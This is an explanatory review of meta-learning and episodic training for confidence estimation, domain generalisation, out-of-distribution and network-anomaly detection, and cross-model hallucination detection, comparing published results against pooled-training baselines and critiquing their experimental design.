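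That would bring the two methods closer together than Qu and colleagues suggest. In their odd-numbered episodes, the share of correct predictions varies at random from 0 to 100%, and in the noisy copies from the example above, it varies from 10% to 90%. The average is 50% in both. Both methods therefore teach a model not to rely on the usual share of errors. The noisy copies introduce new errors and also change the inputs, while the episodes pick from errors the task model already makes.

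### Two methods with different measures of success

A calibrator and a confidence estimator improve different things, so it makes little sense to ask which is better. AUROC depends only on how predictions are ranked, so a calibrator that applies a strictly increasing function to confidence doesn't change AUROC, even if the new confidence values match accuracy much more closely.

Temperature scaling with more than two classes can slightly reorder predictions, because the result depends on all the raw scores. Even so, a very good calibrator could look almost useless in Qu and colleagues' tables. Their estimator might look bad in Tomani and colleagues' tables, because training on batches full of errors can push its scores too low for ordinary use.

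A calibrator also uses only the classifier's raw scores, not the picture itself, so two photographs with the same scores get the same confidence even if one is sharp and the other is foggy. A confidence estimator can give them different scores. A practitioner could use both methods, first training an estimator with episodes to get a good ranking, then fitting a calibrator on noisy held-out pictures to make the estimator's scores usable as probabilities.

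### How to run a fair comparison

The right baseline for episodic training is ordinary training of the same estimator on the same additional samples. A fair test would set aside some labelled pictures before training the task model, because the model makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on pictures it was trained on. On KITTI, it was wrong on only 0.2% of the training labels, compared with 4.5% of pixels in the test set.

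Every version of the estimator would then have access to the same pictures, including the ones set aside and their noisy copies:

- Pooled training uses all of them together from the start.
- Fine-tuning begins with the task model's training pictures and continues on the held-out ones.
- Joint training builds virtual sets from all the pictures and adds their losses.
- Episodes use the same virtual sets, with the inner step.

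Suppose there are 4,000 held-out pictures in ten classes and the task model gets 5% of them wrong, which gives only 200 errors. Noisy copies at five evenly spaced levels of accuracy would contain about 9,500. If fine-tuning on these copies worked as well as training with episodes, the original advantage of episodes might have come from making better use of a small number of errors.

The versions should also get equal computing time. An episode needs a gradient for each of the two batches and another pass for the second derivatives. If all three take about the same time, joint training can make three updates in the time it takes to run two episodes. Each version should get the same number of attempts at choosing settings, using validation data from a source that doesn't appear in the final test.

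The final test should use distribution shifts that no version was trained on. Fog, another camera and another city would be better than noisy pictures, because an estimator can learn to flag noise itself. The results should include AUROC and ECE, with ECE measured before and after applying the same calibrator to every version.

Varying the number of held-out pictures would test the overfitting argument. If Qu and colleagues are right, fine-tuning should do badly with 50 errors and catch up with meta-learning as the number grows. The difference between fine-tuning's AUROC on the pictures it was tuned on and on new pictures from the same source would show how much it overfits. An experiment that reported only one size could favour either method, depending on the size chosen.

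### Fine-tuning on earthquake signals

In the closest existing test, *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) compared meta-learning with pooled training on earthquake data and fine-tuned both on new tasks. Their networks had to decide whether a five-second recording contained a tremor or only noise.

They built 243 tasks by simulating tremors with different sources and ground structures and adding real noise with five times their power. Each task has 210 recordings with a tremor and 210 without. They grouped the tasks by how similarly networks represented them, and kept one branch of 102 tasks for testing. To test a larger shift, they used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

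Their meta-learning methods were Reptile and first-order MAML. Unlike Qu and colleagues' method, both need labelled examples from the new task, so the experiment tests fine-tuning from different initial weights.

Myren and colleagues trained all the networks on roughly the same amount of data, then fine-tuned each for up to 20 steps on 1, 5, 10 or 50 labelled examples per class. They also varied the number of training examples per class in each task, from 10 to 100, and the size of the network, from 389 to 274,017 parameters. They trained 20 networks for each combination, far more repetition than Qu and colleagues report.

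With little data or a small network, meta-learning usually adapted faster and more steadily. On the simulated tasks, this advantage faded as both the data and the network grew, and pooled training with fine-tuning did about as well or better. On the real earthquakes, meta-learning matched or beat pooled training in most conditions, which fits the idea that it helps more when the shift is large. The methods still performed similarly on the earthquakes when there was enough data and the network was large enough.

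The results offer some support for the worry about overfitting. With one example per class and the second-largest architecture, the pooled network eventually reached a higher accuracy than the meta-learned networks on the simulated tasks, but then got worse as fine-tuning continued. Someone with only two labelled recordings has no validation set for deciding when to stop. Myren and colleagues compare the methods mainly by their best accuracy at any step, which hides this problem and probably makes pooled training look better than it would be in practice.

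They also trained separate networks from scratch on each new task. On the real earthquakes, these networks beat both other approaches when each task had plenty of data. But by their description, these networks used up to 150 labelled examples per class from the new task, while the other approaches used at most 50. The result therefore reflects the number of labels as much as the training method.

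Myren and colleagues found that more variety in the training tasks didn't by itself improve accuracy, which matters for how to build virtual sets. They changed how often each training task appeared, so that groups of similar tasks no longer dominated. Accuracy fell on the simulated test tasks, where this shifted training towards tasks less similar to the test tasks, and rose on the real earthquakes, where it shifted training towards more similar ones.

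That is some evidence against Qu and colleagues' claim that the virtual testing set doesn't need to resemble the real test. It doesn't refute the claim, because Myren and colleagues compared only two ways of sampling and allowed adaptation afterwards. But it's a reason to include likely changes in the virtual testing set, such as fog for a car, when they are known.

### The gain that MLDG first reported

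Pooled training is the simplest alternative because it needs no held-out samples or virtual sets. Li and colleagues compared it with MLDG on PACS, their collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They used AlexNet, an early image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Each column of the table gives the percent accuracy on a style that the network didn't train on.

| Training method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
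|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64.9 | 64.3 | 86.7 | 53.1 | 67.2 |
| MLDG without the inner step | 64.4 | 65.4 | 86.7 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| MLDG | 66.2 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |

MLDG gained 2.8 points on average, mostly from sketches. Without the inner step (α = 0), the gain was 0.7, so about three quarters of the gain depended on that step. Qu and colleagues found a similar proportion in their joint-training control. Li and colleagues used an α of 0.0005 for these pictures, the same value Qu and colleagues used for depth, and reported one number for each result, without error bars.

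The MLDG experiments on control problems were each repeated ten times. In one, a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 200. It trained on six pole lengths and was tested on three others. Pooled training averaged 97 with a spread of 73, so it often failed badly. Training on a single random length averaged 134, and MLDG averaged 165 with a spread of only 3.

Pooled training can evidently do harm when the domains require different behaviour, and episodic training may then help more. The size of the gain still depended on the problem. When both the pole length and the cart's weight varied, pooled training reached 144 and MLDG reached 171.

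### The same method with equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) retested MLDG and seven other methods against pooled training. Its testbed, DomainBed, covers seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

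Choosing settings is a separate problem because there is no validation data from the unknown domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Data for choosing settings | Pooled, all seven | MLDG, all seven | Pooled, PACS | MLDG, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.8 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.2 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
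| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

The advantage of MLDG is gone. On PACS, where it had gained 2.8 points, it now did slightly worse than pooled training in all three rows. The standard errors there are mostly around half a point, so these differences may be chance. The small lead for MLDG in the second row comes almost entirely from one artificial collection of coloured digits. (The third row isn't a realistic option, since it uses the test domain.)

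When settings were chosen the same way for every method, no other method beat the average of pooled training by more than one point.

Pooled training's accuracy on PACS rose from 67.2% in the original MLDG experiments to 85.7% in DomainBed, a gain more than six times as large as MLDG's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning.

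Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that their result doesn't refute earlier work, since a method might still help under other conditions. Twenty random attempts also cover MLDG's settings less thoroughly than those of pooled training, because MLDG has more of them. Finally, the task was to name the object in a picture, and they didn't train any model to predict whether the answer was right.

The second row also shows that holding out a whole training domain, which resembles using a virtual testing set, led to worse choices than using ordinary held-out pictures. Most of the drop for pooled training, from 67.0% to 63.8%, again comes from the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

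### When the source of a text gives away the label

Resampling did little for Qu and colleagues' depth estimator, but it was the best remedy in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of text classifiers. Tan, Sheng and colleagues tested the classifiers on what they call provenance shift, a change in how a document's source relates to its label. For example, one hospital's notes might mention drug abuse more often because someone selected notes that mention it. A classifier can then learn to predict the label from the hospital's writing style instead of from what the notes say.

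In the training sets, the positive label applied to about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other. In the test sets, the percentages were swapped. Each method was tried with 16 random choices of settings, then run five times with the best one. The scores are worst-group accuracies, meaning the accuracy on the combination of source and label that the classifier handled worst.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
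|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Fish | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The toolkit contains 19 algorithms but not MLDG. The closest is Fish, which favours updates on which the gradients from different sources agree. The first-order expansion attributes the same preference to the inner step. Fish brought no improvement here, but this is only indirect evidence about episodes, because Fish doesn't score a trial step on a deliberately different virtual testing set.

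Upsampling repeats texts from the rarer combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards texts from the common ones. Either way, the source no longer predicts the label, so the shortcut stops working during training. The depth estimator's training data can't be balanced so simply. Balancing right and wrong predictions gives the estimator no information about how fog looks, and the photographs aren't labeled with the visual cue that will fail.

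Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift in small steps. Worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the test set moved away from the training set. A graded test like this would also suit confidence estimators. It would show whether episodes slow the decline in performance or just raise performance equally at every level of shift, which a single foggy test set can't show.

### Pooled training on fake speech

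The speech study by Qin and colleagues compared pooled training with MLDG on a task closer to detection. On the ASVspoof 5 test set, pooled training had a lower error rate than plain MLDG and both corrected versions, but the margins were small and were not checked with repeated runs.

ASVspoof 5 also supplied part of the training data, so this test should be the easiest for pooled training. Correcting the gradients helped on recordings from outside the laboratory, but those figures only compare versions of MLDG with one another, so they don't measure the gain over pooled training.

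This kind of trade-off makes sense, because a penalty on steps that help only some domains can stop a detector from using cues that are reliable in familiar recordings. Someone whose future data will look like the training data would then get a worse detector in exchange for protection they don't need. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since Qu and colleagues still found a tiny gain on KITTI itself.

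### Why do the results disagree?

One likely reason is that the ordinary training is already strong. DomainBed randomly changes the colour, brightness and cropping of its training pictures, which makes some shortcuts unreliable. If pooled training already includes this variety, episodes can add less. The digit experiments of Qiao and colleagues fit this explanation, since generated pictures brought most of the improvement and episodes added less than a point.

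Qu and colleagues added two general remedies, dropout and mixup, to the original depth estimator, and neither worked nearly as well as training with the episodes. But neither imitates a change in lighting or contrast. Adding random colour and contrast changes would be a better test, because the clusters in the even-numbered episodes probably differ in those properties. If that raised the AUROC on clear Cityscapes photographs from 0.849 to around 0.90, much of the clusters' benefit would be achievable without meta-learning.

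The kind of label could also matter. A confidence estimator for depth has very few errors to learn from, whereas the classes in PACS are much more balanced. This would explain why episodes that vary the share of errors help the confidence estimator and have no counterpart for PACS. But label imbalance can't be the full explanation, because the episodes that varied only the inputs are much closer to MLDG and still raised the AUROC on clear photographs from 0.849 to 0.900.

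Network size is a less convincing explanation. In the earthquake study, the advantage of meta-learning shrank as networks grew, and DomainBed used a larger network than the original MLDG experiments. But the depth estimator has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest earthquake network, and it gained the most from meta-learning.

The original paper's comparison may therefore have favored the new method. The history of MLDG is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its first results also included a control without the inner step, which also suggested that the step produced about three quarters of the gain. The gain then disappeared when other researchers changed the network and gave pooled training the same tuning. The depth result is much larger and holds across several test sets, so it may well replicate better, but an independent group should expect a smaller gain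 than Qu and colleagues report.

DomainBed's tuning method would be practical for a single estimator. Testing 20 random settings each for joint and episodic training, and repeating the search three times, would take 120 training runs.

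## How are episodes used to recognise inputs from unknown classes?

In each episode, the program picks a few labelled classes to treat as known and another to treat as unknown, then tests how well the model tells new pictures of the known classes from new pictures of the unknown one. Because any labelled class can serve as the unknown, training examples are easier to find than for a confidence estimator, which needs scarce examples of a task model's mistakes. With 60 labelled classes, there are about 300 million ways to pick five known classes and one unknown.

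Here the detector only has to decide whether an input comes from a known class, regardless of whether the classifier labels it correctly. The classes used as unknowns in training must not reappear in the final test.

### Learning fake pictures

*OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) extends MAML's search for a good starting point to recognising unknown classes. In each episode, the network gets five pictures of a single class, such as sunflowers, and then has to separate new sunflowers from pictures of other classes. MAML's usual trial step fails here because all five labels are 1, which teaches the network to answer 1 to everything.

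Their remedy is to learn three or five fake pictures that always have the label 0. The pixel values of these fakes are parameters, trained together with the network. An episode has four steps:

1. The network takes a trial step from the shared starting point, using the five real pictures and the fakes.
2. The program alters each fake so that the adapted network is more likely to mistake it for a sunflower.
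3. The program returns to the starting point and repeats the trial step, this time with the altered fakes as well.
4. The program tests the result on 25 new sunflowers and 25 pictures of other classes. The gradient of this loss updates the starting point and the original fakes.

The alteration in the second step is

z′ = z + b·sign(∇L)

Here z is a fake picture and ∇L is the gradient of the adapted network's loss with respect to the pixels of z. The method also learns a separate step size b for each pixel. Using only the sign of the gradient keeps the change from becoming tiny when the gradient is small.

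The altered fakes are close to real sunflowers in the network's features, which tightens the boundary. In one example, the network gave a picture from another class a 0.987 probability of being a sunflower after adapting with only the original fakes. With the altered fakes, the probability fell to 0.267.

The deployed system needs five labelled pictures of each known class and no pictures of unknown classes. It adapts separately to each known class, producing one yes-or-no classifier per class, and rejects a picture if all the classifiers output no. A user can therefore add a class without repeating the original training.

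Jeong and Kim compared OOD-MAML with two established detectors applied to networks that had also learned from episodes. ODIN rescales the class probabilities and slightly alters the input to widen the gap between known and unknown classes. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the classes. On miniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, OOD-MAML rejected 67.7% of unknown pictures at a threshold meant to accept 95% of known ones. The best of the other detectors, a version of ODIN, rejected 18.3%.

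That gap overstates OOD-MAML's lead. Its accuracy was 62.1%, against 54.9% for the ODIN version and 50% for guessing. The test had equal numbers of known and unknown pictures, so accuracy is the average of the share of known pictures a detector accepts and the share of unknown ones it rejects. OOD-MAML's accuracy means that it accepted only about 56% of the known pictures, while the ODIN version accepted about 92%. Jeong and Kim had set OOD-MAML's threshold on training classes, and it didn't work well for new ones.

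The learned fakes don't explain all of OOD-MAML's lead, since ordinary MAML reached 54.2% when Jeong and Kim gave it the same kind of fakes and an extra class for unknowns. On Omniglot, a much easier collection of handwritten characters, the threshold did carry over, and OOD-MAML reached 97.1%, compared with 95.2% for this version of MAML.

### Fitting a density in closed form

Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, used neither fakes nor inner gradient steps. Their network f turns each input into a list of features. For every known class k, the program then fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the features of the labelled examples:

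μ_k = (1/n) Σ f(x)

C_k = (1/n) [Σ (f(x) − μ_k)(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ + rI]

The sums run over the n examples of the class. μ_k is their average, and C_k is their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The small term rI keeps the spread above zero in every direction. The score for a new input is the negative logarithm of its density under all the classes together, so inputs in sparsely populated regions get high scores.

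A fit like this has a closed form, so the program computes the best values directly instead of searching for them. The program can also differentiate the formulas to calculate how a change in the network would alter the fit and the resulting scores. It therefore doesn't need the second derivatives that come from differentiating through a trial gradient step.

Suppose there is one known class and one feature, and the five examples have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3 and the variance is 2, leaving out r. A new picture of the known class with the value 5 gets a score of 2.3, and a picture of an unknown class with the value 9 gets 10.3. For every such pair, the training objective includes

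1/(1 + e^−(u_unknown − u_known))

where u is the score. This is close to 1 if the unknown picture has a much higher score and close to 0 if it has a much lower one. The average over all pairs is a smooth version of AUROC, and each episode changes the network to raise it.

Five examples can only show how a class varies in four directions, but the text network has 256 features. In the remaining directions, the width of the Gaussian comes entirely from r, which the program learns across episodes. Most of each Gaussian's shape therefore comes from earlier tasks rather than the five examples.

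The deployed detector needs a few labelled examples per known class, as OOD-MAML does, but it takes no gradient steps. Training it on Omniglot took 4.6 hours, compared with 13.2 for OOD-MAML on the same kind of processor. The table gives AUROC for five detectors, all tested on classes absent from training.

| Detector | Photographs (miniImageNet) | Patents | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | 0.673 | 0.873 | 0.828 |
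| Same, trained only to classify | 0.621 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| OOD-MAML | 0.672 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.520 | 0.875 | 0.826 |
| One Gaussian for all classes | 0.539 | 0.878 | 0.828 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same fit at deployment. In the second row, the network learned to separate the known classes from one another, using episodes that contained no unknowns. It scored 4 to 5 points lower than in the first row on each collection, which is good evidence that simulated unknowns help.

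The evidence for this choice of density is more mixed. On photographs, giving each class its own covariance worked far better than the Mahalanobis detector, which uses one covariance for all classes. But OOD-MAML did equally well on photographs, and a single Gaussian that ignored class labels was just as good on both text collections. All the competing methods also learned their features in episodes, so the experiment did not test pooled training.

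Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *HyperMix* that recent OOD detectors failed to beat simple baselines when they had only a few examples of the known classes. Their method also uses real classes from outside the episode as outliers, so it needs no separate outlier dataset.

### A stream that keeps drifting

A car camera's images may change from sunny to foggy over a day while the known classes stay the same. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, trained a detector to adapt to such changes. They divided the network into a large feature extractor, a small adapter and a classifier. Only the adapter and the classifier change at deployment.

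The training episodes imitate the drift. The program has labelled pictures from the original conditions and unlabelled ones from a sequence of altered conditions. For each condition in turn, the inner step adjusts the adapter and the classifier to lower

classification loss + distribution distance + λ × outlier loss

The first term uses the original labels. The second measures how much the network's outputs differ between the original and altered pictures, so lowering it makes the network treat both alike. For the third, the program fits a Gaussian to each class in feature space and draws virtual outliers from its low-density regions. It then trains the classifier to give these outliers low scores and the altered pictures high ones. After several conditions, the program updates the feature extractor on other pictures from the same sequence.

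In the main test, the known classes came from CIFAR-10. Training used seven kinds of artificial damage to the pictures, and the test used seven others, including fog and frost. For each new condition, the detector could adapt using 100 unlabelled pictures and the original training set. The pictures from unknown classes had the same kinds of damage but came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Wu and colleagues included a baseline that fine-tuned an ordinary classifier on the same 100 pictures, without virtual outliers. The table gives percentages averaged over the two unknown collections. All four rows use the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw scores.

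| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adaptation | 57.1 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned | 62.9 | 52.9 |
| Trained on all damaged pictures at once, then fine-tuned | 58.7 | 35.6 |
| Meta OOD learning | 70.6 | 64.1 |

Fine-tuning gave less than half of the improvement in AUROC. LogitNorm, the strongest fine-tuned rival with any score, reached 66.4%. The ordinary classifier in the second row never had access to the damaged training pictures. Adding them in the third row didn't help, but that row used a different training objective and no virtual outliers, so it isn't a joint-training control for the episodes.

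A second experiment used handwritten digits, rotated by up to 60 degrees in training and by 120 to 174 degrees in testing. With rotated letters as the unknown classes, removing the virtual outliers lowered AUROC from 96.5% to 94.1%. Introducing the outliers earlier in training raised AUROC to 99.7% but lowered accuracy on the digits from 35.6% to 28.7%.

Those accuracies are very low, partly because a 6 turned by 174 degrees looks like a 9, so the detector correctly accepted many digits that the classifier mislabelled.

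### Attacks that nobody has labelled

Network operators have plenty of normal traffic but few labelled attacks, and the next attack may belong to a new family. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (Roy, Mili and Boker, 2026) uses the two kinds of data in different training loops. The inner loop uses only normal traffic to train an encoder, which compresses each record into 128 features, and a small classifier head, which scores how normal the record is. The outer loop freezes the encoder and adjusts the head on a balanced mix of normal records and attacks, with 5 to 50 samples from each attack family chosen for tuning. Each episode combines different normal traffic with different attacks.

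The outer loss penalises low scores for normal traffic and high scores for attacks. A further term penalises a small gap between them:

max(0, m − g)

where g is the average score of normal traffic minus the average score of attacks, and m is the desired gap.

The inner loop alone has the weakness that Jeong and Kim found in MAML. Every target is 1, so the network can fit the targets by labelling every input as normal. Only the outer loop discourages this. The attacks can affect the encoder only indirectly, through the head that the next inner loop starts from.

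The method also keeps its inner updates, whereas Qu and colleagues discard theirs. It never tests a trial update on other data to learn how the encoder should change. It alternates between two kinds of ordinary training, so its results are weaker evidence about virtual training and testing than one would expect from its name.

The finished detector needs no examples of a new attack and doesn't adapt. Roy and colleagues tested it on traffic from ordinary computer networks and from connected household and medical devices. The first table covers the five attack families left out of the tuning. For each family, it gives the AUROC of the new method and of the best of five rival methods.

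| Family never used in tuning | New method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS-HOIC (flooding a server) | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| Infiltration | 0.830 | 0.757 |
| Mirai (hijacked devices) | 0.958 | 0.947 |
| Spoofing (false identities) | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Web attacks | 0.945 | 0.883 |

The new method came first on all five, although choosing the best rival separately for each family favours the rivals. The results for the seven families used in tuning are quite different:

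| Family used in tuning | New method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.864 | 0.907 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| GoldenEye | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| Slowloris | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| DDoS | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| DoS | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.947 | 0.988 |

Here the new method led on only one family and tied on another. It's odd that a detector would beat its rivals on unseen attacks but lose on those used to train it. One possible reason is that the frozen encoder limits how closely the head can fit the tuning attacks, which would hurt performance on those families but help on others by reducing overfitting.

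The published figures may also contain errors. F1, a common summary of precision and recall, is calculated from those two numbers. For infiltration, the published precision of 0.718 and recall of 0.983 give an F1 of 0.830, but the paper lists 0.830 as the AUROC and 0.735 as the F1. If someone swapped the two, the true AUROC is 0.735 and the new method scores below its best rival. If the same swap happened for DDoS-HOIC, the new method's true AUROC there is 0.990, higher than published. One rival, ResAD, has the same four figures for Mirai as for Slowloris, a different attack in a different collection. Until Roy and colleagues clarify these figures, small leads like the one on Mirai shouldn't count for much.

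The held-out attack families weren't entirely unseen, because Roy and colleagues stopped training at a point where the detector did well on both those families and the tuning attacks. An operator couldn't do this with attacks that don't exist yet. Roy and colleagues also didn't try the simplest control, which would train the encoder once on normal traffic and then fine-tune the head on the same attack samples, without episodes.

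Tuning on more samples per family did not consistently improve detection of unseen attacks. In one set of runs, AUROC on these attacks was 0.821 with 5 samples, 0.797 with 20 and 0.846 with 50. With 50 samples, the average gap between normal and attack scores was 0.90 for the tuning families but only 0.0003 for the unseen ones. The scores still ranked unseen attacks above normal inputs fairly well, but an operator would have to set the alarm threshold extremely precisely, and a threshold chosen on known attacks could easily miss most of the new ones.

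### What adaptation changes

Adapting the detector at deployment lets the user choose which classes count as known. Iwata and Kumagai give the example of a new factory that has few pictures of its manufacturing faults, while older factories have many of theirs. The new factory can supply five examples of each familiar fault, and the detector flags anything else. A detector that is fixed after training doesn't allow this. Roy and colleagues note that normal traffic from an unfamiliar network often triggers false alarms, and their model can't learn after training that such traffic is harmless.

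The detector depends heavily on the examples it receives. In the calculation with the values 1 to 5, if someone mislabels a picture as known and the last value becomes 15 instead of 5, the average rises from 3 to 5 and the variance from 2 to 26. The unknown picture at 9 is then less than one standard deviation from the average, so the detector would probably accept it as known.

Unlabelled adaptation carries a similar risk, because the outlier loss of Wu and colleagues raises the score of every picture in the adaptation set. If 10 of the 100 pictures show unknown objects, the program trains the detector to accept those objects. In the experiments, all 100 pictures came from known classes, but on a real road somebody would have to check this and could label the pictures at the same time.

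### When real unknowns differ from the simulated ones

Episodes can only use classes that someone has collected. Iwata and Kumagai tested classes outside the training data by training on miniImageNet photographs and testing on two other collections. In one test, five CIFAR-10 classes were known and house numbers were unknown. In the other, they reversed the roles.

| Detector | House numbers unknown | CIFAR-10 unknown |
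|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | 0.619 | 0.989 |
| OOD-MAML | 0.669 | 0.656 |
| ODIN with class averages | 0.799 | 0.199 |

The detector in the last row did not adapt at all. Its AUROC of 0.799 in one direction and 0.199 in the other means that it scored house numbers as more suspicious in about 80% of pairs, whichever collection was supposed to be known. It had learned what looks unusual compared with miniImageNet and did not use the examples of the known classes. On the first test alone, it would have looked like the best detector.

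The Gaussians did use the examples, but they worked much better when the house numbers were the known classes. This is probably because digits form tight groups in feature space, whereas a Gaussian fitted to five varied photographs has to be wide and may cover the house numbers too. A related problem is that other density models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures.

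The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes a similar method, SMUG, for data such as networks of linked documents. In each episode, SMUG treats some of the labelled classes as artificial unknowns. The survey warns that the value of this training depends on how closely the artificial unknowns resemble what the detector must later reject, and that new classes, new domains and strange backgrounds require different training contrasts.

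Real inputs from unknown classes may also differ from the training data in several ways at once. A detector trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given a drawing of a fox, where both the class and the style are new, and it should still accept a drawing of a cat. MLDG's episodes change only the domain. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that builds its episodes by class as well as by domain, so that the boundary around the known classes doesn't favour some of them. These episodes are closer to the combined shift than anything Iwata and Kumagai simulated in training, but they can't include a class or style that nobody has collected.

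### What ordinary detectors now offer

ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector date from 2017 and 2018, so beating them is weaker evidence than it once was. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors that need no episodes, using convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They grouped the collections of unknown inputs by whether they were near, at a middle distance or far from the training data.

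For convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest raw score did best on near collections, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best on far ones. One of these, CTM, compares a picture's features with the class averages. For transformers, most of the best scores on middle and far collections measured how much of a picture's features the main patterns in the training data left unexplained. A version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales the features beat the original in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks but was rarely among the best.

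An episodic method should therefore be compared with several current detectors, chosen to suit its network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier choose them without using any images from unknown classes. They took eight measurements of how tightly and regularly a network's features cluster by class, and used them to predict a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 detectors. For a type of convolutional network that the predictor hadn't been trained on, the best detector on the shortlist had an average shortfall from the best of all 22 that was 55% to 80% smaller than CTM's.

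Part of that gain comes from allowing eight attempts. On near collections, the average shortfall was 2.08 for CTM, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the predicted shortlist. The advantage over random shortlists mostly disappeared on transformers and on networks trained on ImageNet. Even so, the predictor uses only the trained network, whereas episodes require a new round of training.

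These detectors had full training sets, so their ranking may not hold with five examples per class. But tests with few examples have become harder too. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, and uses the thousand classes of ImageNet as the known ones. Jeong and Kim's networks had four or five small convolutional layers and learned five classes at a time. It is not known whether simulated unknowns still add 4 to 5 points when the features are as good as CLIP's. Researchers could find out with a comparison like the first two rows of Iwata and Kumagai's results.

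## Does the approach carry over to errors of language models?

A language model can give a fluent answer that is false, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a confidence estimator whose task model generates text instead of predicting depth. Many detectors use the language model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A small network learns from labelled answers which patterns in these numbers are associated with mistakes.

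After training, the detector may have to score answers from another model, or answers from the same model on another subject. A change of model is especially hard for detectors that read hidden states. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three existing detectors on each of three language models whose hidden states had the same length. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on and fell to near chance on the other two. The 17th number in one model's hidden state need not mean the same as the 17th number in another's, so a rule learned on one model is mostly meaningless on the next.

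### Each language model as a domain

Deng and colleagues used eight open models from three families: Llama (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen (8, 14 and 35 billion) and Ministral (8 and 14 billion). The models answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading, school mathematics, short Python programs and calls to software tools. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. Admitting ignorance counted as correct, so the label was 0 only if the model gave a wrong answer.

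In each test, the detector trained on two families and scored answers from the third. The test questions were new but came from the same seven benchmarks.

The detector, CHORD, pads all hidden states to a common length and cuts each one into 64 blocks, so three tokens and three layers give 576 pieces per answer. An attention network then processes the pieces along with information about each pair, such as their distance apart and the similarity of their contents. The idea is that relations between pieces are more alike across models than the pieces themselves.

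A preliminary test without episodes supports this. Detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on another model. With simple, fixed relations as input, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73. So part of CHORD's ability to transfer comes from its inputs, whatever the training method.

### Learning a loss from the held-out model

Each episode picks one source model at random for virtual testing and uses the others for virtual training. The program then takes two trial steps from the same parameters φ, one ordinary and one with an auxiliary loss h:

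φ_plain = φ − α∇L_tr(φ)

φ_aux = φ − α∇[L_tr(φ) + λh(φ)]

The auxiliary loss is itself a small network. It receives the features that the detector has computed for a batch of answers, but not the labels, and outputs a single non-negative number. The program tests both trial versions on the held-out model's answers and adjusts the parameters of h to lower

tanh(L_te(φ_aux) − L_te(φ_plain))

Tanh keeps extreme differences between −1 and 1. The result is negative if the auxiliary loss made the step more helpful for the held-out model. The program then discards both trial versions and updates the detector on L_tr + λh, using only the virtual training batch. This method, Feature-Critic, comes from earlier work on domain generalisation.

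The gradient of the virtual testing loss changes the confidence estimator directly in the update rule of Qu and colleagues, whereas in CHORD it changes only h, which then influences the detector. CHORD can also use the learned loss without a held-out model. For the last tenth of training, it freezes h and trains the detector on all the source models together, and the finished detector doesn't need h.

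For small steps, the difference between the two virtual testing losses is approximately

−αλ∇L_te·∇h

The program therefore favours an auxiliary loss whose gradient points in a similar direction to that of the held-out model's loss. For example, if a feature correlates with correct answers in some models and wrong answers in others, h might learn to discourage its use.

CHORD uses α = 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, so αλ is only 0.00005. This is less worrying than the tiny alignment term in the depth experiments, because h has its own objective. AdamW, the optimiser for h, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even a tiny objective can change h at a normal rate.

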